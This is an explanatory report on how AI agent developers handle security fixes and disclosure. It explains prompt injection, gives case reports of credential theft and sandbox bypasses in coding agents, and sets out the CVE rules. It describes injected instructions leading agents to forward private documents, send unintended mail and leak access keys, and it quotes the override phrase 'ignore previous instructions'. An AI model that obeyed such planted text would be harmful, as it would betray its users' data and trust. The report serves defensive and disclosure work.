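# Confidential Security Fixes for AI Agents and Their Effect on Shared Defensive Knowledge

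## What a security fix for an AI agent is and what publishing it would reveal

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read outside material and act for a user, such as by searching the web, editing files or sending messages. An attacker who influences an agent can use those tools too. Companies that build agents continually fix security flaws in them. Makers of ordinary software have an established process for announcing such fixes, but agent developers follow it inconsistently and often publish little about what was wrong, what they changed or how well the change works. Some of this secrecy may protect users, because attackers also read security notices, but it may also leave other companies vulnerable to an attack that one company already understands.

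### How an agent comes to follow a stranger's instructions

An agent that summarises a user's email and can also send messages, for example, combines a language model with a harness. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs tools, checks permissions and limits access. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the harness fetches the messages and puts their text in the model's prompt, along with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The model then outputs either a summary or a request to use a tool, such as a request to send a certain message to a certain address. The harness carries out any tool request.

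Suppose one of the morning's messages comes from a stranger and contains a hidden instruction for any assistant to find the user's tax documents and forward them to an outside address. If the model follows it, the harness receives a well-formed request to send mail and sends the documents. In this attack, called prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The attacker can do this by sending an email, without access to the user's account.

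The weakness comes from the basic way language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from treating a visitor's input as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token from a single sequence containing everything in its prompt, and nothing in that process separates data from instructions. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and that they should plan to limit the damage.

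Developers use tags in the prompt to separate their instructions, the user's words and the output of tools, and they train the model to give each its proper weight. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines why these tags fail as a boundary. A model can misidentify the role a passage belongs to and treat text from a web page or an email as if it came from someone with authority. The degree of this confusion predicts whether an attack will succeed. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (reported in Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

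### Four places to make a fix

The developer of the email agent can retrain the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI trained a second language model to attack the agent. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns a full trace of how the agent would reason and act. The attacking model uses the trace to revise the injection and tries again. One attack it found began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacking model, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and moved all Atlas users to the new version.

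This kind of retraining makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not remove the flaw, and OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. Users of a hosted service get the new model automatically, because the maker can update the product for everyone at once. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, or has tied its product to an older version, stays exposed until it switches to the new model.

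A second option is a classifier, a separate program that screens what goes into the model or what comes out. In the email case, it might flag the stranger's hidden line before the model processes it, or stop the outgoing message. Classifiers also only make attacks less likely to succeed. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. On a hosted service, the developer can add or adjust a classifier without users having to do anything. Users may notice only that it occasionally blocks a harmless message by mistake.

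Good classifiers can nonetheless make a large difference. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, 3.7% of attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in browser tests when the model worked alone. With two more layers, one scanning incoming material for hidden instructions and the other blocking dangerous actions, none succeeded across 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of about 2.3% even if the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet, which they are not.

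A change to the harness need not depend on the model recognising an attack. For example, the developer might allow the agent to send mail only to addresses the user has approved. The stranger's text can still mislead the model into requesting that the tax documents go to the outside address, but the harness will block the request. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, classes such limits as deterministic controls, along with sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can touch) and limits on network traffic. It also describes a more ambitious design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program and runs it in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. This prevents text from a stranger's email from silently taking over the commands.

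A harness change can remove the harm altogether for the route it covers, but other routes stay open. The resignation letter in OpenAI's example went to the user's own chief executive, whose address would be on almost any approved list. Data can also leave by channels other than email. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports weaknesses that exposed customer records to attackers through prompt injection combined with DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Tight limits also make an agent less useful, because one that can write only to known contacts cannot answer a new customer.

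Some harness flaws are ordinary programming errors, such as a permission check that never runs, and a developer can correct those completely. If the harness runs on the developer's servers, the correction reaches everyone at once, but if it is installed software, such as a coding agent on a programmer's laptop, each copy keeps the flaw until its owner updates it. Many products combine an installed program with a hosted model.

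The last option is documentation. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of sites it does not need, to check each confirmation request before approving it, and to avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to review all email and take whatever action is needed. Such advice does not remove the flaw, and it reduces the risk only for people who read and follow it. A developer also cannot keep the advice secret, because it has to reach users.

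All four are mitigations. A mitigation is any change that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful, whether or not it removes the flaw.

### What a developer can disclose, and to whom

Suppose the developer of the email agent learns of the tax-document attack, retrains the model and restricts outgoing mail to approved addresses. The developer now has five pieces of information that it could publish or withhold separately.

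The most basic fact a developer could publish is that the flaw existed. A user who knows this can look through the sent folder for messages that nobody meant to send. The developer could also list the versions that had the flaw, or the dates for a hosted service, so that users can check whether they were exposed and, with installed software, whether they still are. Finally, the developer could explain how the fix works, either in outline (retraining plus a restriction on recipients) or in enough detail for another company to copy it.

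A fourth piece is how well the fix works when tested. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack achieves its aim. A single rate means little without the test conditions. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in about 25 attempts, so some test cases evidently resisted repeated attacks.

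The type of attacker matters as much as the number of attempts. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* cites earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the particular defence, succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Anthropic partly addressed this problem when it launched its Claude browser extension, by using an adaptive attacker and comparing the model alone, with its old safeguards and with improved ones. Such a comparison shows readers how much of the protection comes from each layer.

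The fifth piece is the attack text itself, the wording in the stranger's email that worked.

Each piece can go to different people. Affected users need to know what to check and whether to act. Rival developers may have the same weakness in their own agents. Outside researchers can test whether the fix does what the developer claims. Releasing a piece to everyone also gives it to attackers. In practice, notifying every user of an agent with millions of users amounts to publication, and a secret shared among many rivals could leak from any of them.

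### The routine for ordinary software

Software flaws are usually announced using a CVE record, a public entry with a unique number that identifies one vulnerability and the products it affects. The number lets a supplier, its customers and a researcher confirm they are discussing the same flaw. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a record must name at least one affected product, give a description and a type or cause where known, and link to a public source. It need not contain a working attack or test results for the fix.

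A CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, is an organisation that the programme allows to assign these numbers within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products, so the company responsible for a flaw often writes its public record. Others are research groups, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

An advisory is a supplier's public notice of a flaw, the versions affected and what users should do. The CVE Program requires a supplier that is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) to have a public place for this information that anyone can access without registering, but allows it to restrict access to further details. A silent fix is a security fix shipped without an advisory or a release note that identifies it as a security fix.

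The advisory usually follows coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the supplier and the two agree on a publication date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has long acted as an intermediary in such cases, notes in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that the joint announcement typically omits critical details, such as the proof of concept (a working example of the attack), to slow attackers down. CERT/CC also points out that announcing a problem before users have a remedy can give attackers the advantage.

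According to CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, disagreements about disclosure tend to be about when to publish, how much detail to include and who should receive it. Flaws in websites and cloud services are published less often, because the operator can repair them in place. Most agents that people use through a company's website or app are in that group.

### What "confidential" can mean

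The table shows four ways the email agent's developer could handle the fix, and who would learn each piece of information in each case.

| | Silent fix | Notice to customers | Closed exchange with rivals and researchers | Public advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That the flaw existed | No one | Affected users | Rivals and researchers | Everyone |
| Versions or dates | No one | Affected users | Rivals and researchers | Everyone |
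| How the fix works | No one | No one | Rivals and researchers | Everyone, in outline |
| Test results | No one | No one | Researchers | No one |
| Attack text | No one | No one | Rivals and researchers | No one |

A journalist could fairly describe a silent fix, a notice to customers or a closed exchange as confidential, but their effects differ. After a silent fix, a user whose tax documents went to a stranger has no reason to look for the leak. A notice to customers gives that user a reason, but it doesn't help people who use a rival's agent with the same weakness. A closed exchange helps the rival but leaves the original victim uninformed. Even the public advisory leaves out the results that would show whether the fix works.

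Real announcements do not fit these patterns exactly. In its Atlas post, OpenAI disclosed a new class of attacks, demonstrated one of them and outlined the fix, but gave no success rates or version numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing, so it reveals more about how well the models resist attacks in general than about any one repaired flaw. A developer can also delay disclosure, for example by keeping the attack text private for three months and then releasing it.

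### What others lose and what attackers are denied

The effect of withholding a piece of information depends on what users, rival developers and researchers fail to learn, and on how much attacker uplift it prevents. Attacker uplift is the extra ability attackers gain from published information. It could be small if attackers would have found the same thing on their own.

The effects of publishing a fix depend on which details are released. The dates when users were exposed to the flaw help them check for damage, and are of little use to attackers once a hosted service has changed for everyone. With installed software, attackers can also use those dates to find copies that still have the flaw. A detailed account of the fix helps rivals copy it and may help attackers design around it. However, keeping a design secret for safety conflicts with Kerckhoffs's principle, the old rule in cryptography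 that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

The attack text is the hardest case. A rival developer could use the stranger's email to test its own agent the same afternoon, and an attacker could try it on every agent on the market. With ordinary software, the danger from a published attack shrinks as users install the fix. If an agent's fix only makes the attack less likely to work, some danger remains even after every user has it. An attack that worked 20 times in 100 before retraining might still work twice in 100 afterwards, which may be enough for a criminal who can send thousands of emails.

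## Case reports of agent flaws fixed without public notice

Most of what outsiders know about unannounced fixes in AI agents comes from researchers who reported flaws and later published their own accounts. Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, is the main source for two of the best-documented cases. One involves coding agents from three companies, and the other involves a safety feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which programmers install on their own computers.

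### One weakness in three companies' coding agents

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Its GitHub Actions service runs programs automatically when something happens in a project, such as an outsider proposing a change. Some projects use it to run AI agents that review proposed changes or respond to bug reports. Guan and researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that an outsider could make such an agent reveal the project's secret access keys by posting text to the project.

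Guan reported the weakness to Anthropic on 17 October 2025, according to the timeline in Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a summary of the published research. The report concerned Claude Code Security Review, a tool that checks proposed changes for security problems. Lyons (2026) describes Anthropic's response in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also expose access keys, and Guan showed that it could. In November, Anthropic paid him $100 and raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 on CVSS, a standard scale with a maximum of 10. It also changed the documentation to warn that the tool was "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only changes from trusted sources. Guan (2026) reports in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that Anthropic changed the code to block one command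 the agent could run.

By then Guan had tried the same idea elsewhere. Google received a report about its Gemini CLI Action on 29 October, 12 days after Anthropic received its own, and paid a bounty on 20 January 2026. Guan says the bounty was $1,337, which is probably right because he was among the people Google credited, though The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* calls the amount undisclosed.

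GitHub received a report about its Copilot coding agent on 8 February. It first closed the report, describing the problem as a known issue without significant security risk. After Guan sent more evidence, GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 on 4 March. Black & White Path says GitHub deployed a fix at that point. In its own reply, which Guan quotes, GitHub called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was still exploring ways to restrict the exposure.

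When Guan published on 15 April 2026, none of the three companies had assigned a CVE number or issued an advisory, and none answered Lyons's questions. Their changes were also modest. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Google added protective instructions to its agent's prompt but left the agent with the same tools. Guan believed a reworded attack would still work against Anthropic's tool, though he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

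The lack of public notice affected users of the agents differently. A project chooses which version of a GitHub Action it runs, and Guan told Lyons he knew that some users were still on a vulnerable one. Those users had no notice that their keys might have leaked or that a later version was safer. Anthropic's documentation did warn them about the type of attack, and a project that followed the advice could have protected itself, but the warning was general and did not include the affected versions, the severity rating or the fact that a researcher had extracted keys in a test. Copilot's users had nothing to update, because that agent runs on GitHub's servers, but a notice would have given them a reason to check whether past tasks had exposed their keys.

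Other agent developers had to wait 180 days after the first report for the weakness to be published. Guan thinks it probably also exists in agents that handle email, workplace chat and software deployment. According to the published accounts, even Google and GitHub learned of it from the researchers, not Anthropic. The researchers caused some of this delay by waiting six weeks to publish after GitHub, the last of the three companies, settled its report. They had a reason to wait, because a detailed advisory from Anthropic in November would have described an attack that still worked on Copilot, months before GitHub received a report about it.

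### Two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox

Claude Code's network sandbox is supposed to block the agent's commands from reaching any internet site that isn't on the user's approved list. The sandbox already had two flaws when Anthropic made it generally available on 20 October 2025.

When users set Claude Code's sandbox to block all outside connections, a flaw made it allow all of them instead. Anthropic released a corrected version on 26 November. The release note mentioned a change to DNS resolution but did not identify it as a security fix.

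A public record followed in December, but not under Claude Code's name. The entry in GitLab's public advisory database, *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), lists the affected product as sandbox-runtime, the software library that Claude Code uses for its sandbox. It also gives the first fixed version and credits a GitHub user called bendrucker with the report. Guan, who had also reported the flaw, asked for a separate record for Claude Code. According to Lyons's *Even Claude agrees* (2026), Anthropic refused because "The root cause is in the library."

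That may correctly describe where the error was, and the entry had everything a security team tracking sandbox-runtime by name needed. But a programmer who knew only the name Claude Code would probably never find it, and so would not learn that a sandbox set to block everything had blocked nothing for five weeks.

The approved-list flaw could make the sandbox allow a connection to a site the user had not approved. According to Anthropic's account in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, its own security team found the flaw. The company added the fix to the library's public code on 27 March 2026 and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate of an internal finding. Anthropic assigned no CVE number and, according to Guan, did not mention the flaw in the release notes.

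Guan told Lyons that he did not dispute this timeline. But in the account he published on 20 May, he wrote that the exposure ended with 2.1.90, a slightly later version. If that is right, a user who had stopped at 2.1.88 was still exposed, although Anthropic's account implies that user was safe. Anthropic is better placed to know what it shipped, but without an advisory naming the fixed version, an ordinary user could check only by reading the code.

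A spokesperson for Anthropic pointed out to Lyons that "Anyone can view" the code change, unlike a fix on a company's private servers. However, the people most likely to read individual changes to a software library are specialists, including attackers looking for recent fixes. They could have studied this one for four days before the corrected Claude Code was available. Most users had no reason to look until Guan's article appeared, 50 days after the fix shipped. He advised anyone who had used a vulnerable configuration on a machine holding access keys to treat the whole period as a possible leak.

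Guan's main complaint was that a broken sandbox gives users false confidence, because they believe a boundary exists. He told Lyons that issuing a CVE record or not could be reasonable, "but the advisory is a must."

Anthropic may have published something about the approved-list flaw later. *@anthropic-ai/claude-code*, the security company Corgea's list of advisories for Claude Code, had 27 entries in late July 2026, none of them for this flaw. The list was not fully up to date, so this is only weak evidence that no record existed.

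### Flaws that did receive a public record

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security published EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider's email make the assistant leak a user's data. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw in its hosted service, but it still published a record, CVE-2025-32711, with a severity of 9.3, and said it knew of no affected customers. Businesses that used Copilot could therefore learn that the flaw had existed and ask what their staff's assistants had been able to read, but the record did not describe how the fix worked or how well it held up in tests.

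Anthropic has itself published many flaws in Claude Code. The 27 entries in Corgea's list are nearly all CVE records, and several concern the same product and even the same kind of protection as Guan's cases:

- GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) covers an error that let commands write files despite a read-only check.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) covers a flaw that let code in a sandbox obtain wider permissions after a restart.
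- GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) covers an escape from the sandbox that allowed files to be written elsewhere on the computer, with the maximum severity of 10.
- GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) covers a way for a malicious project to run code outside the sandbox.

Each entry lists the affected versions, the first fixed version, the type of error and the name or username of the outside researcher who reported it. Users can compare those versions with their own. As with EchoLeak, the entries contain no test results, so researchers must test a fix themselves to learn how thoroughly it works.

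CVE-2026-39861 also shows that a vendor can fix a flaw first and publish it later. Anthropic fixed this sandbox flaw in version 2.1.64 of Claude Code, which must have come out before version 2.1.88 did on 31 March. It published the advisory on 21 April, at least three weeks after the fix. Most copies of Claude Code update themselves, so many users would already have had the corrected version by then. Anthropic published this advisory less than three weeks after Guan had reported the approved-list flaw, yet it issued nothing about that flaw.

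### Similar cases from later in 2026

In a similar case in February 2026, the security company Tenable told Anthropic that a separate tool, Claude Code Action, could let an outsider's proposed change run commands with access to a project's secrets. According to the timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), an automated account on the bounty platform first classed the report as a configuration issue. Anthropic reopened it the same day, after Tenable objected, and rated its severity low and then medium. It had released a fix by 24 March. Users did get an advisory, but it came from Tenable. It names the fixed version but has no CVE number.

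At the Black Hat security conference in August, researchers presented attacks on Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex as each company ran them in its own GitHub projects. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that the companies had shipped similar default settings, so customers who adopted them could also be exposed. Anthropic issued several patches during the disclosure process before it assigned CVE-2026-54316, so a customer who followed only CVE records would have learned of the problem after these attempts to fix it.

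The practice extends beyond the largest companies. In October, Poireault (2026) reported in *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* that researchers at the security company Pillar Security had complained that the developers of OpenCode, another coding agent, silently fixed a critical flaw that let attackers run code on a user's machine. People with older copies did not know they were at risk.

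Anthropic also appears to be building a more regular process. In April 2026 Lindsey Cerkovnik, who then managed vulnerability coordination at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said that AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE programme (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*). She has since joined Anthropic as its head of vulnerability disclosure, according to a SecurityWeek personnel notice. Callahan's (2026) *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* reports that Anthropic became a CVE Numbering Authority on 28 July, but the outlet appears to be machine-written, so the date needs confirmation. The status would remove a practical obstacle for Anthropic but would not by itself determine which flaws it announces.

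### What separates the published flaws from the others

The table compares the main cases on the features most likely to explain the difference.

| Flaw | Kind | Where the product runs | Who found it | Public notice from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Prompt injection | In the customer's GitHub workflow | Outsider | General warning in documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Prompt injection | In the customer's GitHub workflow | Outsiders | None |
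| GitHub Copilot agent | Prompt injection | GitHub's servers | Outsiders | None |
| Block-all flaw | Programming error | User's computer | Outsiders | CVE record for the library |
| Approved-list flaw | Programming error | User's computer | Anthropic, then an outsider | Public code change |
| EchoLeak | Prompt injection | Microsoft's servers | Outsiders | CVE record |
| CVE-2026-39861 | Programming error, usable through prompt injection | User's computer | Outsider | CVE record and advisory |

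The kind of flaw partly explains the pattern. Anthropic told Guan that its review tool was not designed to withstand prompt injection, and GitHub described a limitation of its architecture. A company that regards a weakness as part of the design may think it has no defect to announce. GitHub did, by contrast, publicize a conventional flaw. On 4 March 2026, the day it paid Guan, the security company Wiz reported a critical error in how GitHub handled uploaded code. GitHub repaired its website in less than two hours and later published a full account, *Securing the git push pipeline*. The error also affected a version of GitHub that customers run themselves, which gave the company another reason to disclose it.

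EchoLeak does not fit this explanation, because it also depended on prompt injection and Microsoft gave it a record. The approved-list flaw does not fit either, because it was an ordinary programming error that Anthropic could correct completely. Anthropic has even issued an advisory for a flaw whose only remedy was better wording. In that case, which GitLab lists, Claude Code asked users whether they trusted a folder without making clear what they were agreeing to, and Anthropic rewrote the question. Yet when Anthropic changed some wording in Claude Code Security Review after a report it rated 9.4, it published no advisory.

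Whether a product is hosted or installed predicts public notice less well than one might expect. Companies have the least practical reason to announce fixes to hosted services, but EchoLeak was in a hosted service and was publicly disclosed. Most of the unannounced fixes in the table were in software where customers chose which version to run, and a notice would have been most useful to them.

Who finds a flaw could affect whether it is disclosed, because an outside researcher can publish if the company does not. All four Claude Code records listed earlier credit an outsider, while the approved-list flaw is the only case here that a company says it found first. But outsiders sent the coding-agent report to Google, GitHub and Anthropic, and none of the three issued an advisory. Some internally found flaws may also have records. The GitLab entry for CVE-2026-21852, a flaw that could expose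 a user's Anthropic keys, names no reporter, though that does not prove Anthropic found it.

A fourth possibility is that publication depends on which component has the flaw. The numbered Anthropic records described here are for the main Claude Code package, except the block-all flaw's record, which names the library. The company's less visible fixes were in that library or in separate tools that run on GitHub. A company might handle flaws in its main product more consistently than flaws in the parts around it. This explanation fits Anthropic's cases better than the others do, but there are few cases, and the approved-list flaw still reached users through the main product. These comparisons leave aside whether the CVE rules required a record in any of the cases.

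### What the case reports leave out

Researchers decide which disputes to publicise, and they have little to write about when a company handles a report smoothly. Guan is the main source for both of the long cases, and the news stories rely heavily on his account. Anthropic's reply in May added an important detail, that its staff had found the approved-list flaw before he reported it. Google and GitHub might have added similar details in April, but neither answered Lyons.

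The cases also involve software that was unusually open to inspection. Outsiders could examine sandbox-runtime because its code is public, and Guan could take apart the copy of Copilot's software that he obtained. Outsiders can inspect much less of an agent that runs entirely on a company's servers. If its maker finds a flaw, retrains the model and tells nobody, an outsider may never have anything to report. The approved-list flaw became widely known only because Guan found it independently within days of its repair. Nobody can count the unannounced fixes for flaws that only the developer found, so estimating how common such fixes are requires surveys of developers.

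None of the reports shows that silence led to harm. That would require a victim who was attacked after the fix existed and who would have updated the software or replaced a stolen key after reading a notice, and none of the reports identifies one. OECD's *Claude Code AI Sandbox Vulnerability Exposes Sensitive Developer Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, notes no confirmed exploitation of the sandbox flaws. The Next Web refers to agent vulnerabilities "already being exploited in the wild" but names no victim of the weakness that Guan reported. The absence of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because people who never hear of a flaw are unlikely to look for its effects.

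## How the CVE rules treat flaws in AI agents

The CVE rules recommend that companies publish many of the flaws they find in AI agents, but they rarely require it. They also bind only CNAs, and Anthropic apparently did not become one until July 2026, after the sandbox and coding-agent fixes described above. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. It shows how the same flaws would be treated today, though it does not reopen earlier decisions about CVE numbers.

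The rules use "must" for a CNA's duties, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. A CNA that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules can lose its status. Most of the rules that determine whether an agent flaw becomes public use "should".

### From a private report to a public record

Suppose the developer of the email agent is a CNA for its own products. A researcher reports privately that a stranger's message can make the agent forward tax documents, and the developer must decide whether this is a vulnerability. The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also covers conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. Sending private documents to a stranger fits both parts of the definition. Under Rule 4.2.3, the developer may not refuse to assign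 a CVE number solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud.

The developer might reply that the agent worked as designed and that the user chose risky settings. The August revision expanded the guidance on this point. CNAs should treat default settings that allow direct exploitation as vulnerabilities, but they may exempt defaults that are consistently well documented and widely known. A warning like the one Anthropic added to Claude Code Security Review could support such an exemption in future, but it would be a weak defence for the period before the warning existed.

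The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the supplier, has the right of first refusal, meaning the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the supplier declines or does not reply within 72 hours, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the number. If the flaw is still private and the supplier denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher must open a dispute.

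A researcher who is willing to publish can therefore obtain a CVE number against the supplier's wishes. A new rule, 3.2.4.2, strengthens the researcher's position by requiring a CNA to offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that would obstruct the assignment or the record. A CNA that doesn't offer this loses its right of first refusal. The rule could matter for bug bounties that pay researchers on condition of confidentiality, but it makes no difference to flaws that only the developer knows about.

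Rule 4.2.2.2 comes closest to a general call for publication. A CNA should disclose a flaw and assign a number if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the CNA or supplier needs to act or assess their risk. The tax-document flaw seems to meet both conditions, because users need to check what their agents have sent. But the rules leave both conditions to the CNA's judgment. Under Rule 4.4.3, a CNA should also assign a number if it cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, but this helps only when the CNA admits it is unsure.

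If the developer decides to keep a flaw secret, rule 4.2.5 forbids it from assigning a CVE number unless someone else has disclosed the flaw or is expected to. The rule keeps the public list free of numbers that nobody can look up, but it also means that a secret fix leaves no trace in the CVE system that outsiders could count.

If the developer publishes a CVE number, it must publish the record within 72 hours. The record also needs a separate public source, such as an advisory, because the flaw cannot first be made public in the record alone.

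Anyone may dispute a record or a decision about a CVE number. If a dispute is never resolved, the record carries a "disputed" tag with an explanation. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which governs the programme, record a disagreement in October 2025 about how to handle these cases. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make a final decision, while others preferred to show readers both positions. Prompt injection is likely to produce more of these disputes, since suppliers and researchers often disagree about whether it is a flaw or a known limit of the design.

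### Sandbox bugs and library flaws

The rules most clearly favour publication for a sandbox bug in installed software. A sandbox that allows connections it should block violates an explicit security policy, so the bug is a vulnerability. Users have to update, though many do so automatically, and anyone who kept access keys on the machine still has to judge whether they leaked. A CNA in Anthropic's position should therefore have published the approved-list flaw in Claude Code. Rule 4.2.2.2 applies regardless of who found the flaw, so it would not matter that the company's own staff found this one.

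When several products are vulnerable because they share code, such as a library inside an agent, rule 4.2.13 forbids CNAs from assigning more than one CVE number. Anthropic's refusal to give Claude Code a separate number for the block-all flaw was consistent with that rule, since the faulty code was in the sandbox-runtime library.

However, one CVE number can cover several products, so the record could have listed Claude Code as well. Rule 4.1.11 says that an advisory for a product should cite the CVE number of the library flaw. A short notice telling users which versions of Claude Code contained the faulty library would have followed this rule. Guan therefore had a stronger case for an advisory than for a second number, although the rule does not require the supplier to issue an advisory.

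Other kinds of software have this problem too. At a July 2026 forum summarised by the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a library flaw to the products that contain it. The CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026) describes a pilot meant to help, in which suppliers that are CNAs can add information to a library's record about how the flaw affects their own products. A programmer who searched for the product's name could then find the record.

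Rule 4.2.14 covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions or specification, whether or not they share its code. If there is a secure way to use the functions or specification, each product that uses them insecurely must have its own number. If there is no secure way, all the products must share one number. A CNA that is unsure should assign separate numbers.

This rule could matter a great deal for agents because many companies build them on the same few models. A harness can make at least some uses of a model safe, for example by restricting who the agent can email, which suggests that each agent without such a limit should get its own CVE number. But if no agent that reads outside material can be secure, one number would cover all of them, and the record would hardly help users choose between products. The three coding agents in Guan's report came from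 different companies and probably shared no vulnerable code, so three separate records would fit the rules better.

### Retrained models and bypassed classifiers

A developer that retrains a hosted model to resist an attack can argue that the model is the wrong place to look for a vulnerability. The chip maker NVIDIA argues that the real vulnerabilities are usually in the frameworks and applications that load a model. The CVE Program's AI working group made a similar point when it presented a draft guide to the CVE Board in October 2025. But this argument only moves the CVE record from the model to the application, which in this case is the email agent that sent the tax documents.

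The developer also cannot avoid publishing a record merely because retraining does not fully fix the flaw. Under rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists, and under rule 4.2.8 they may treat the weakness left by an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability. If a hosted service has no version numbers, the record can give dates instead. It is less clear how many records the developer should publish. CNAs should assign separate numbers to flaws that a supplier can fix independently, but one round of retraining may weaken hundreds of differently worded attacks, which would probably belong in one record.

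The decision then depends mainly on rule 4.2.2.2. Users of a hosted agent have nothing to install, but some may need to check whether it has already leaked their data. A developer that searched its logs and found no sign of an attack could reasonably conclude that nobody else needs to act. It could then say nothing and stay within the rules. Outsiders could not judge how thorough the search was.

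Suppliers have even more room to stay silent about a bypassed classifier. Suppose an attacker rewords the hidden instruction so that the classifier rates it as harmless. Under rule 4.1.6, which the CVE Program clarified in August, getting past an inherently imperfect detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability. The exceptions are a technique that is fundamentally ineffective and a specific flaw in the supplier's implementation. A classifier that skips attachments because of a programming error would fall under the second exception. A filter that blocks only the phrase "ignore previous instructions" might fall under the first, but the rules give no failure rate at which a technique becomes fundamentally ineffective.

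The rule makes sense for spam filters and antivirus programs, which miss things every day, because a record for each miss would be useless. The security company Zafran reports that the CVE Program's AI working group reached a similar early conclusion about prompt injection that merely evades detection.

If the classifier misses an attack and the agent forwards the documents, the agent has violated the user's security policy. That may be a vulnerability in the agent even if the classifier's mistake was not. A company could avoid this conclusion by describing each successful prompt injection as a miss by an imperfect filter. Many defences against prompt injection are imperfect filters, so rule 4.1.6 probably gives agent developers their best argument for publishing nothing.

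### The precedent of cloud services

Cloud companies went through a similar dispute. For years they rarely assigned CVE numbers to flaws they fixed on their own servers, because customers had nothing to install.

That began to change in 2024. In June, Microsoft said it would publish CVE records for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to do anything, and Google Cloud made a similar commitment in November. Rewritten rules for CNAs took effect on 8 August, including the ban on refusing a CVE number solely because of the type of technology. Records for products offered only as hosted services now carry a tag, so security teams can separate them from flaws they have to patch.

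Microsoft's record for EchoLeak a year later fits this practice. But the 2024 commitments covered only critical flaws, and each provider decides which of its flaws are critical. The commitments were also voluntary, and OpenAI later chose a narrower policy.

### AI companies as numbering authorities

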